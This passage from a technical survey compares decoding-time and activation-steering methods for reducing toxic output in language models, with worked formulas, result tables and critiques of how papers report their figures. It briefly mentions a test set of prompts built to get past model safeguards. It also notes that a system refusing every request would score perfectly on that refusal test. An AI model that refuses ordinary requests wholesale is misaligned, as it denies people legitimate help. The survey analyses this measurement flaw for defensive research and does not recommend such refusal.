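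RAD also worked on larger models, though less well. On LLaMA 65B, β = 100 lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232. Raising β to 500 lowered it to 0.133, but nearly tripled perplexity and made the text more repetitive. Deng and Raffel suspect this is partly because LLaMA divides text into different tokens from GPT-2, so the reward model receives token sequences unlike those in its training data.

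### SASA: a boundary in the model's own hidden states

A method that uses the writing model's own hidden states avoids the mismatch between vocabularies. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose one, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. They first run the model over two million labelled comments from the Jigsaw collection that Deng and Raffel used, and save the hidden state at the last token of each. They count the 1,401,758 comments labelled exactly 0 as nontoxic and the other 597,754 as toxic, including any with a label as low as 0.1.

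The method treats the two groups as clouds of the same shape with different centres, μ₁ for nontoxic and μ₂ for toxic. With Σ as their shared covariance matrix, which describes that shape, the best boundary between two such clouds is a flat one given by

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

The point b lies halfway between the centres, and w is perpendicular to the boundary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which comments vary a lot anyway. These formulas give the boundary directly, so SASA needs no iterative training.

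During decoding, SASA appends each candidate token to the prefix, computes the hidden state g of the longer text, and measures its distance from the boundary:

m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

A positive margin m means that the text lies on the nontoxic side. A softmax turns the candidates' margins into shares π that add up to one, and the new probabilities are

softmax( z + β π )

Take hidden states with only two dimensions, a nontoxic centre at (7, 5), a toxic centre at (1, −3) and a covariance matrix that changes nothing. Then b is (4, 1), w is (3, 4), and the length of w is 5. If "You are such a donkey" has the hidden state (3, 0.5), its margin is (−3 − 2)/5 = −1. With the logits from the DExperts example and β = 5, the whole calculation is:

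| Token | Hidden state | Margin | Share π | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| donkey | (3, 0.5) | −1 | 0.04 | 50.6% | 5.1% |
| darling | (6, 2) | 2 | 0.71 | 30.7% | 89.0% |
| puzzle | (5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.26 | 18.6% | 5.8% |

"Puzzle" lies on the nontoxic side and still loses more than two thirds of its probability, because the candidate with the largest margin gets most of the total share. The strength of the steering also depends on the number of candidates. Among 20 tokens with similar margins, each has a share of about 0.05, so at β = 50 a very toxic extra candidate loses at most 2.5 logits relative to the others, which divides its odds by about 12. In the three-word example, β = 50 would leave "darling" as practically the only choice.

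Ko and colleagues report an example in which an angry prompt ends in "I wish you". The model assigned "die" a probability of 0.03 as the next token, alongside 20 other candidates. SASA reduced this probability to 0.003.

They also prove that, at a single step, their rule gives the best trade-off between the average share π and the KL divergence from the original probabilities. This does not guarantee that the finished text is the best one possible, because the margin describes the text so far and not, as a value function would, how the text is likely to end. A harmless-looking word that usually leads to an insult gets a low margin only if the hidden state already reflects that risk.

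### SASA's results at equal perplexity

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD on continuations of the same number and length. The "challenging" prompts are those that had consistently led older models to write toxic text. Each cell gives expected maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | RAD, β = 500 | SASA, β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, nontoxic | 0.327 (6.62) | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.083 (12.12) |
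| Llama-2-7B, nontoxic | 0.323 (5.14) | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.101 (7.59) |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | 0.870 (5.28) | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |

SASA has the lowest toxicity in every row, but the same β does not mean the same amount of steering in the two methods, so it is fairer to compare them at equal perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, SASA at β = 50 has a perplexity of 10.16, about the same as RAD at β = 500, but its expected maximum toxicity is 0.191, compared with 0.114 for RAD. RAD also has lower toxicity on Llama-2-7B with nontoxic prompts. With challenging prompts, the two are about equal at a perplexity of 7.0, and SASA does better only at the strongest settings. At least on ordinary prompts, SASA's main advantage is therefore that it needs no second model.

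On Llama-2-7B with challenging prompts, even the strongest steering left 45% of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Much of what remained seems to have been plain swearing. When Ko and colleagues also banned 403 words, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. The ban may have done the same kind of damage as banning the letter "e", which led Qwen to write "hamburgars".

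A fluent continuation with a low toxicity score can also change the subject of the text. One prompt quotes an insult that breaks off at "you have no". Llama-2-7B continued with more hatred, while the version steered by SASA wrote "idea what it's like to live with an eating disorder". The steered continuation is inoffensive but has little to do with the insult. An editor who wanted to keep the story of an angry man would not have written it, and neither toxicity scores nor perplexity measure this change of subject.

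### ARGRE: rewards for hidden states

SASA uses hidden states to change probabilities, whereas ARGRE, the method in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), changes the hidden states themselves. ARGRE starts from 2,000 pairs of texts, each with a nontoxic and a toxic version. The nontoxic versions come from Wikipedia articles, and PPLM, used here to increase toxicity rather than reduce it, produced the toxic ones.

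For each pair, they subtract the last token's hidden state in the toxic version from that in the nontoxic version. They then reduce these differences to one direction d using principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in a set of vectors. Since one side of each pair comes from an encyclopaedia, d may also partly represent an encyclopaedic style.

A pair of texts provides only two examples, one at each end of the scale. To fill the gap, ARGRE constructs artificial hidden states between them. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the nontoxic and toxic states at the same token position and N for the number of intermediate points, the point number λ is

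h_λ = h⁺ + λ/(N+1) · [ d · (h⁻ − h⁺) ] d

Suppose h⁺ lies at 4 along the direction d, h⁻ lies at −4, and N is 7, as in the main experiments. The seven intermediate states then lie at 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. Each pair of neighbouring states, including h⁺ and h⁻, becomes a training example in which the less toxic state should get the higher reward, so one pair of texts yields eight comparisons instead of one.

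The reward model is a small network with two layers. It gives every token's hidden state a reward r, and a text's reward is the sum over its tokens. The training loss for a comparison is

−ln σ( 0.05 · (R⁺ − R⁻) )

where R⁺ and R⁻ are the two sums and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the sums are 30 and 10, the model prefers the nontoxic version with a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

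ARGRE then edits the hidden state h in two stages at every decoding step:

1. It compares the reward of h with r̄, the average reward of nontoxic hidden states. If r(h) is lower, it adds (r̄ − r(h)) · d to h. Otherwise it skips this stage.
2. It takes five small steps in the direction that increases the reward fastest, each half the length of the gradient.

If the average is 1.2 and the current state has a reward of −0.8, the first stage moves the state two units along d. A state with a reward of 1.5 stays where it is until the second stage. The first stage is a mild form of selective steering that moves a state further the more dangerous it appears. Using the difference in reward as the distance is a rule of thumb, since moving a state two units may not raise its reward by two.

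All these edits take place in the last layer, so they never enter the key-value cache and act much like a correction to the logits. ARGRE therefore has to edit again at the next step.

### The figure of 62.21%

Xiao and colleagues report that ARGRE reduces toxicity by "up to 62.21%" across eight models. Their own results show that this is an average and not a maximum. They used challenging prompts and the open classifier Detoxify, and they report the average score of the outputs, not the highest of several. For five of the eight models the results are:

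| Model | Toxicity | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% → 18.5% | 61.6% | 9.0 → 12.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 45.5% → 5.8% | 87.4% | 8.6 → 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8% → 18.3% | 57.2% | 7.1 → 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 34.8% → 14.4% | 58.5% | 7.4 → 12.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 41.7% → 17.7% | 57.6% | 6.4 → 11.4 |

The eight reductions average 62.2%, or 58.6% without OPT, whose perplexity doubled. Each is measured against the same model without steering. ARGRE's improvement over GenARM, the strongest competing method in the study, is smaller. GenARM reweights next-token probabilities with a token-level reward model. On LLaMA-30B, it left toxicity at 23.8% with a perplexity of 15.6, while ARGRE's output was about a quarter less toxic and was also more fluent.

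Most of the benefit comes from the first stage. Without the five gradient steps, the mean reduction in toxicity was still 59.6%, and perplexity was slightly lower. The artificial hidden states also help reduce toxicity. On LLaMA-7B, toxicity was about 26.6% when the reward model was trained on the original pairs alone, and 18.1% when seven intermediate states were added. GenARM reached 23.9% on the same model, so ARGRE would have done worse than GenARM without the intermediate states. With them, 100 pairs of texts were enough to reach 22.2%.

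The edits did little harm to other abilities. Average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.5. But perplexity on the model's own continuations rose from 7.3 to 13.0 on average. Part of this increase is unavoidable because Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity with the unsteered model. After a very abusive prompt, that model predicts more abuse, so even a well-written polite reply would have high perplexity.

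### LTLA: looking ahead with a simpler model

SASA and ARGRE estimate danger from the current hidden state. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LTLA, or "Learning to Look Ahead", which instead calculates what is likely to follow. LTLA uses the exact per-step rule from the theory but calculates the values with a much simpler language model.

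This simpler model is a hidden Markov model, which at every step is in one of a fixed number of latent states. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so the probability of a harmless ending can be computed backwards from the end, one step at a time, without listing any continuations.

Suppose there are two latent states, calm and hostile. The model stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A token from the calm state leaves the text harmless with probability 0.99, and a token from the hostile state does so with probability 0.8. With one token to go, the chance of a harmless ending is

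0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971

from the calm state, and 0.819 from the hostile state. Repeating the calculation with these results gives 0.931 and 0.686 for two tokens. Now let the prefix be "You are", with "right" and "such" equally likely to come next. If "right" leads to the hostile state with probability 0.1 and "such" with probability 0.7, their values are 0.906 and 0.759, and the rule raises the probability of "right" from 50% to 54%. Neither word is toxic, so a classifier of the text so far would have little reason to prefer one to the other.

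The backward calculation doesn't depend on the prefix, so the system can run it once and store the results. To keep the calculation exact, Yidou-Weng and colleagues need an equally simple toxicity classifier, which gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights. This classifier can't use context, so "donkey" has the same weight in an insult as in an advertisement for beach rides.

Ordinary hidden Markov models also make poor use of the prefix. In an example from the paper, changing "coach" to "employee" in "They fired the coach after just one" hardly affects the predicted next word, although "season" fits the coach sentence far better. LTLA corrects this by adding a single layer that takes the language model's hidden state as input and estimates which of the latent states (typically 4,096) the text is in. The developers trained this layer and the hidden Markov model together on ten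 million texts that GPT-2 Large had generated.

On GPT-2 Large, LTLA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5%. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. An earlier method with an ordinary hidden Markov model, TRACE, had already achieved 0.163 and 1.6%, so the better use of the prefix contributed little to detoxification. (The main text of the paper calls the drop from 0.254 to 0.015 a change in "average toxicity", but the full results identify these numbers as the toxicity probability.)

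### Mixed scores in the LTLA comparison

The comparison with older methods looks much more impressive than it should. Yidou-Weng and colleagues give PPLM an expected maximum toxicity of 0.520, which would mean that a method for reducing toxicity had raised it from 0.385. The results of Deng and Raffel, who rescored the older methods' texts with Perspective in May and June 2023, suggest a simpler explanation. In the table below, each cell gives expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability:

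| Method | Yidou-Weng and colleagues | Deng and Raffel | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.385, 25.4% | 0.384, 25.7% | 25.57 and 11.31 |
| PPLM | 0.520, 51.8% | 0.376, 24.0% | 32.58 in both |
| GeDi | 0.363, 21.7% | 0.242, 5.5% | 60.03 in both |
| DExperts | 0.314, 12.8% | 0.201, 2.1% | 32.41 in both |
| LTLA | 0.152, 1.5% | not tested | 29.81 |

For each of the three older methods, the two papers report the same perplexity to the second decimal but very different toxicity scores. Deng and Raffel took these perplexities from earlier publications. Almost certainly, both papers describe the same texts, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues copied toxicity scores produced by an older version of Perspective, which rated more text as toxic. Their figures for the unsteered model and for LTLA fit the newer version's scale.

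LTLA's lead over DExperts shrinks from 0.162 to about 0.05 with the rescored figure. The comparison also leaves out RAD, which reached 0.148 in Deng and Raffel's test, slightly below LTLA's 0.152. The two tests used different sampling settings, so this doesn't establish that RAD is better. At the setting where it reached 0.148, RAD raised perplexity by 21% over its unsteered baseline, while LTLA raised it by 17% over its own.

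Perplexities from different papers are just as hard to compare. GPT-2 Large without steering has a perplexity of 25.57 in the LTLA paper, 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's paper and 6.62 in Ko and colleagues' SASA paper. The SASA paper lists DExperts at 32.41, which is about five times its own baseline but only about a quarter higher than LTLA's. Only a study that generates and scores all the texts itself can support a ranking of these methods.

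### Long answers

The RAD and SASA experiments both steered outputs of only 20 tokens, or about 15 words. Tests this short can't reveal the slow accumulation of errors that Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrated, or harm that begins late in an answer.

Even a very low toxicity rate in short continuations can also add up over a long answer. With β = 500, SASA on GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 continuations for 0.8% of nontoxic prompts. If every prompt carries the same risk, the chance is about 0.03% per continuation. A 1,000-token answer is as long as 50 of these 20-token continuations, so at a constant risk about 1.6% of such answers would contain something toxic. The real figure could be higher if steering gradually damages the text, or lower if a nontoxic beginning makes later toxicity less likely.

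In a long test by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, GPT-2 Large wrote 1,000-token continuations while LTLA looked 128 tokens ahead. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and what appears to be the toxicity probability fell from 22.6% to 0.6%. Perplexity stayed at about 13.7, and the variety of word pairs declined slightly. Taken at face value, these results are as good as those for short texts.

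However, the unsteered model's figures are suspicious, because the share of prompts with a toxic text was slightly lower than in the short test (22.6% instead of 25.4%), even though longer texts have more room for toxic passages. Perspective's limit of 501 characters could explain this. If the researchers submitted each text as a whole, Perspective scored roughly the first tenth of it. Even without such a limit, one insult among several hundred ordinary words may not raise the whole text's score above 0.5. The test is good evidence that LTLA does not ruin the fluency of long texts, but weaker evidence that it keeps them free of toxic passages to the end. Scoring every sentence separately would show whether it does.

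### Instruction-tuned models

The best evidence for instruction-tuned models comes from SASA. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, an earlier version of the same paper, give these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on challenging prompts:

| Setting | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.727 | 89.2% |
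| SASA, β = 100 | 0.283 | 20.8% |
| SASA, β = 300 | 0.243 | 17.7% |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.234 | 17.1% |

On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, SASA's strongest setting reduces expected maximum toxicity by 68%, compared with 51% on the untuned Llama-2-7B. At a perplexity of about 7.4, expected maximum toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD, a much clearer lead for SASA than on the older models. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes toxicity easier to recognise in the hidden states. This is plausible, but the two Llama models also differ in age and training data, so a comparison with untuned Llama 3.1 would be a better test.

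ARGRE's reductions were about as large on fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and LLaMA-7B as on the originals. In LTLA's only test on an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct wrote captions of up to 32 tokens for images from hateful memes. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.249 to 0.188, while perplexity rose from 2.4 to 3.6. The steered model's prompt also included an instruction to avoid hateful language, which may explain part of the drop, since that instruction alone lowered toxicity to 0.224.

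These tests show that steering every token can work on instruction-tuned models of up to about eight billion parameters, but mostly when the prompt is abusive and the model merely continues it. Steering helps less on ordinary prompts because these models rarely respond to them with toxic text, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures.

Harmful requests are a more realistic danger for such models, and Xiao and colleagues report one test of ARGRE on them. They gave Mistral 7B 700 prompts designed to overcome a model's safeguards. For this test, they built the reward model from 128 pairs of harmless and harmful examples rather than from examples of toxic language. ARGRE raised the share of refusals from 45.1% to 73.0%, while GenARM raised it to 68.4%. They counted only whether the model refused, and the test included no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored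 100%.

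## Experiments that vary which tokens are steered

Steering every token can cut toxicity sharply, but tests of such methods don't show how many of the interventions were necessary. To find out, Eshraghi and colleagues gave every method the same steering direction and strength, and allowed each to steer up to the same share of tokens.

The experiments used two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. For toxicity, the direction was the sum of the vectors for the ten features most elevated in toxic text compared with neutral text. All methods pushed the same layer along the steering direction, away from toxicity in one task and towards fear or sadness in two others.

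### A threshold and a feedback rule

Both of their rules use the alignment h_t · u, where u is a vector of length one that points towards the desired behaviour. Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers whenever the alignment is at or below a threshold τ:

m_t = 1 if h_t · u ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set τ on separate examples so that CFP steers the chosen share of tokens. CFP has no memory of earlier tokens.

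Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It expresses the alignment as ŝ_t, the number of standard deviations above the average, and calculates a probability of steering. With the paper's default settings, the formulas are

e_t = 0.75 − ŝ_t

ē_t = 0.8 ē_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t

p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2 ē_t

Here e_t is the shortfall from a target of 0.75, and ē_t is its running average over roughly the last five tokens. The constant p_0 adjusts the rule to the budget. The result is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

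This example uses the five words "Well, you people never listen", with each word as one token. The alignments are invented, and steering does not change them. The CFP threshold is 0.25 on the same scale as the alignments, and p_0 is 0.

| Word | Alignment ŝ | Shortfall e | Running average ē | CFP steers? | CLABS steers with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.15 | No | 0 |
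| you | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.01 | Yes | 0.55 |
| people | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.08 | No | 0.47 |
| never | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.16 | No | 0.48 |
| listen | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | Yes | 0.60 |

CFP steers two words and CLABS steers 2.1 on average. "You" and "listen" have the same alignment, but CLABS is slightly more likely to steer "listen" because that word follows three poorly aligned words. The memory has little influence at these settings. A lasting shortfall changes the probability of steering only 17% more than a shortfall of the same size that changes sign at every token.

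### What the choice of tokens is worth

Eshraghi and colleagues compared their rules with choosing tokens at random and with rules that steer where the model is most uncertain about the next token. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS shifted the score of a toxicity or emotion classifier two to three times as far as these alternatives did. On fear and sadness, CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens.

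A test on toxic prompts measured how much each part of CLABS contributes. Gemma wrote up to 64 tokens per prompt, and every version steered half of them. Steering random tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, CLABS without its memory lowered it by 0.21, and full CLABS lowered it by 0.24. Most of the gain over random steering therefore comes from steering the tokens that are poorly aligned at the moment. The memory adds 0.03, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.02 across three runs.

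To measure side effects, the researchers also steered answers to 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. These are the perplexities:

| Tokens steered | Gemma, less toxicity | Gemma, more fear | Llama, less toxicity | Llama, more sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| All | 41.2 | 48.6 | 36.9 | 40.3 |
| Random half | 30.2 | 33.1 | 27.8 | 30.2 |
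| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 27.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Steering every token does a lot of damage. In the first column, it also raises the share of repeated three-word sequences from 0.01 to 0.09. When asked to continue "Let's be friends!!", a model steered towards fear at every token wrote "The dark of death and dying alone!" With CLABS at half the tokens, it wrote about being afraid of public speaking.

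The toxicity columns may make CFP and CLABS look better than they are. The researchers confirmed that all methods steered nearly the intended share of tokens on the toxicity and emotion prompts, but they did not report the shares for AlpacaEval. If they set the thresholds on toxic prompts and kept them for AlpacaEval, CFP and CLABS would rarely have steered tokens in harmless answers, whereas random steering would still have changed half the tokens. This can't explain the fear and sadness columns, because the prompts for those tasks were neutral. CLABS is well ahead of random steering there too, so its advantage in fluency is probably real.

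The strength of the push also varies somewhat, because a correction applied to all methods keeps the projection onto the steering direction between 0 and 40. For toxicity on Gemma, the nominal push is −35, so a very toxic state at 38 moves to about 3, while a milder one at 10 stops at 0. CFP and CLABS select the states that get the largest pushes, which may account for part of their effect on toxicity. It doesn't explain their better fluency, since larger pushes should harm fluency more.

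Belitsky and colleagues warned that the effects of repeated steering might compound. In the first column, steering a random half of the tokens raises log perplexity by 0.27, and steering the other half as well raises it by a further 0.31. The slightly larger second increase is consistent with mild compounding, but the results vary too much between runs to confirm it.

### When the feedback is stable

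Because steering changes the alignment that CLABS measures, the rule could in principle overshoot and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it does not, provided that alignment follows a linear equation:

ŝ_{t+1} = φ ŝ_t + (1 − φ) b + g m_t + noise

where φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, and g is the gain from steering one token. If κ_p and κ_i are the weights on the current shortfall and the running average (1 and 0.2 above), and β is the weight of the newest token in that average (0.2), the rule is stable when

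0 ≤ φ − g κ_p < 1 and 0 ≤ g κ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g κ_p) / β

Suppose φ is 0.6 and g is 0.3. The first expression is then 0.3 and the second condition becomes 0.06 < 11.7, so the rule is stable by a wide margin. The average alignment settles at a fixed level, which is generally not the target. In this example, for a given p_0, the memory reduces the remaining gap by about 8%.

The proof applies only while the calculated probability is between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the probability goes from 0 to 1 over one standard deviation of alignment. If alignment is normally distributed, at most 38% of tokens fall in that range. For the other tokens, CLABS either always steers or never steers, as CFP would. The linear model therefore probably describes a minority of the steps, and even for those it predicts alignment rather than text quality.

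### Steering only the start of an answer

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested a much simpler rule, which they call Prefix Steering. It pushes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for a few tokens, and then stops for good. They compared spans of one and five tokens with full steering on Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) and OLMo 3 (7B and 32B).

Three of their five tasks were to produce positive sentiment, politeness, and safe responses to harmful requests from HarmBench. The other two concerned the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers averaged the hidden states for examples with the desired property, did the same for examples without it, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They tried both adding this direction to the hidden state and using COAST, which rotates the hidden state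 to a chosen angle from the direction without changing the hidden state's length.

For each span, they chose the steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal accuracy on a separate task. For the first three tasks, they measured that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The accuracy requirement matters because strong enough steering can make a model refuse everything, including exam questions.

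On OLMo 3 7B, steering a short span of tokens kept most of full steering's safety gain on HarmBench and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less. Steering longer spans made the model slightly safer but reduced accuracy more. A language model judged the responses, counting refusals and harmless answers as safe. Nonsense did not count as safe, so it could not raise the safety score.

The pattern was similar across the other models and tasks, although full steering gave more control in some cases. Steering five tokens also tended to give more control than steering one, but again lost some accuracy. Short spans are therefore better for a developer who wants to preserve a model's abilities, but not necessarily for one who wants the fewest harmful answers. A plain instruction in the prompt worked well for sentiment and politeness, but steering worked better for safety.

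The comparison may somewhat understate how well full steering works. When adding a direction, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the previous one. If the best strength for full steering lay between two of these, they would have had to choose one that was too weak or one that did unnecessary damage.

The description of the safety direction is also puzzling and may have the two sets of examples the wrong way round. In it, the direction runs from harmful to harmless examples, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that pushing models towards harmfulness makes them refuse.

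A push can also fade gradually instead of stopping. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 600, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the steering strength falls from 600 to 119 after one step, 38 after two, and below 1 after eight. Xie introduced the decay because steering at a constant strength could make a model keep repeating "Since" instead of solving a mathematics problem. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments on OLMo 3 7B, linear and exponential decay had no consistent advantage over steering for a short span with a fixed end.

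### Trading duration for strength

A single push can replace several weaker ones if later tokens pay enough attention to the steered position. Suppose a developer adds λr at several positions, where r is the steering direction. If a_i is the attention that a later token pays to position i, Zhu and Zhu show that a single push at position j has to have the strength

β* = λ · (sum of a_i over the steered positions) / a_j

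If four steered positions have attention weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 0.40, so steering only the first position requires twice the strength to match steering all four. After 100 steered tokens, the first position might have a weight of 0.02 and all steered positions together 0.60, so steering only the first would need 30 times the strength. No fixed strength can therefore reproduce full steering at every point in the answer.

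The formula is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. When Zhu and Zhu compared one steered position with 128 on OLMo 3 7B, β* came closest, of the strengths they tested, to reproducing the attention output. They did not use β* to choose strengths for the main experiments, because an exact copy of full steering might also copy its loss of accuracy.

Their theory also explains how one altered token could act like an extra instruction. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 1 to the last prompt token and would give a weight of 3 to an added instruction token. The head's output is the same as with the added instruction if the prompt token's value is replaced by one quarter of its old value plus three quarters of the instruction's value, and its key is changed so that it receives a weight of 4. A single push can achieve this under mild conditions, but only for one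 attention head and one later token at a time. The match would no longer be exact for another later token that gave the instruction, say, twice the prompt token's weight instead of three times.

### Answer formats long after the push

The two mathematics tasks test whether the effect of brief steering lasts. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem and had to end with "The answer is", followed by the result in plain text or inside a LaTeX box. Zhu and Zhu obtained the steering direction by comparing hidden states at the end of the prompt with and without the formatting instruction.

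Steering the first token or the first five tokens often controlled the last line, which came after all the reasoning. Prompting the models to use the box worked well, but prompting them to use plain text was less effective. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text works against that tendency.

This is better evidence of a lasting effect than a refusal, because a model tends to keep refusing once it has written "Sorry". But the steering only has to influence one line whose form is known, so the experiment doesn't show that the same steering could prevent an insult at an unpredictable point in a long answer.

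### Why the two experiments favour different tokens

Both experiments show that steering every token is unnecessary. CLABS steers wherever the text drifts, while Prefix Steering steers only the tokens at the start.

Differences between the tasks could explain part of this. A model usually commits to a refusal in its first few words, while it can make a local error anywhere in the answer. But steering short spans also worked for sentiment and politeness, which are properties of the whole answer, much like the fear and sadness in the experiments of Eshraghi and colleagues.

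Output length doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. If the effect of brief steering wore off, brief steering should have done worse in Zhu and Zhu's tests, which allowed up to 512 tokens for sentiment and politeness and far more for mathematics, than in Eshraghi and colleagues' main tests, which stopped at 128.

The type of model is a better candidate. Zhu and Zhu appear to have used models trained to follow instructions. Such a model learns to follow an initial request throughout its answer, so steering at the end of the prompt might also affect the whole answer. A base model just continues a text, and web text can change tone or subject from one sentence to the next. Neither team tested both types, so this is a guess.

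The experiments also differ in how many tokens they steer and how strongly. Steering one token out of 128 is a budget of 0.8%, whereas the smallest budget in the comparison with CLABS was 10%, or about 13 tokens. Zhu and Zhu could steer more strongly over a shorter span, while Eshraghi and colleagues kept the nominal strength the same at every budget. Steering a single token at that strength might have had hardly any effect.

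Zhu and Zhu's test of Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) comes closest to a direct comparison. ACT steers more strongly when a probe gives the current hidden state a low score for the desired behaviour. Adaptive methods gave more control in several settings on OLMo 3 7B, but usually with some loss of accuracy. However, ACT used fixed settings from its original paper, whereas Prefix Steering used strengths chosen for each task.

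A fairer test would use the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts. One method would steer the first five tokens and the other would steer the five least aligned tokens, each at the strength that works best for it. If steering the first five tokens worked better only on the tuned model, the type of model would be the likely explanation.

### Pushing harder where the risk is higher

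A developer need not decide between steering a token fully and leaving it alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, abbreviate their method to DSAS and use it to scale any existing form of steering. If T(h) is the hidden state after full steering and g is a number between 0 and 1, the new state is

(1 − g) h + g T(h)

A probe in each layer estimates how closely the state resembles those of toxic text, and this gives g, the fraction of the full steering to apply. If full steering would move the state (2, 6) to (6, 2), then g = 0.25 moves it only to (3, 5). ARGRE's first stage also pushes a state further the more dangerous it looks, but DSAS separates the decision of how far to push from the steering method.

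The probes need very little data. The researchers used 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, averaged the hidden states within each sentence, reduced each average to five numbers and fitted a logistic classifier. Averaging meant they didn't need to know which word made a sentence toxic, but it also meant the probe was trained on whole sentences and then used to classify single tokens, which is a drawback.

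They measured toxicity on a separate set of prompts and varied the overall steering strength. The table gives the lowest toxicity they reached while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by no more than 5% and accuracy on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, fell by no more than 3%.

| Steering method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Average-difference vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
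| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, a learned transformation | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| The same with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

DSAS improves both methods on all three models. This is possible because the probe should rarely react to Wikipedia text, so DSAS can steer more strongly on toxic prompts without exceeding the 5% limit. As with the selective method of Singh, Xu and colleagues, the Wikipedia figures are weak evidence about how DSAS affects the texts it changes.

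One example shows the benefit of leaving harmless text alone. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man. With ordinary steering, the model continued the story with programming code. With DSAS, even at twice the overall strength, it wrote that the old man "had many children". Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with DSAS wrote about other food instead.

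These methods must all act before the harmful token appears, but FASB (Gan and colleagues, 2025) can also act afterwards. According to Eshraghi and colleagues, it tracks the hidden states during generation, decides whether and how strongly to steer, and then goes back and regenerates the affected tokens.

Eshraghi and colleagues left FASB out of their comparison because it has no fixed budget of steered tokens. Counting steered tokens would also understate the computation FASB uses, since the model generates tokens that are deleted when it backtracks. FASB triggers backtracking from outside the model, whereas some newer models learn in training when to discard their own text.

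### One change to the prompt

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, alter only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Their method, TIDE, finds the change by trial and error:

1. The model completes the prompt, and Perspective scores the completion. If the score is below 0.5, the search ends.
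2. The system makes N small random changes to the embeddings and has the model complete each altered prompt.
3. It uses the new scores to estimate the direction in which toxicity rises fastest.
4. It moves the embeddings a short distance the other way, keeps them close to the original, and starts again.

If X stands for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity of the completion, U_i for a random change and μ for its size, the estimate in the third step is

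(1/N) Σ_i [ Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X) ] / μ · U_i

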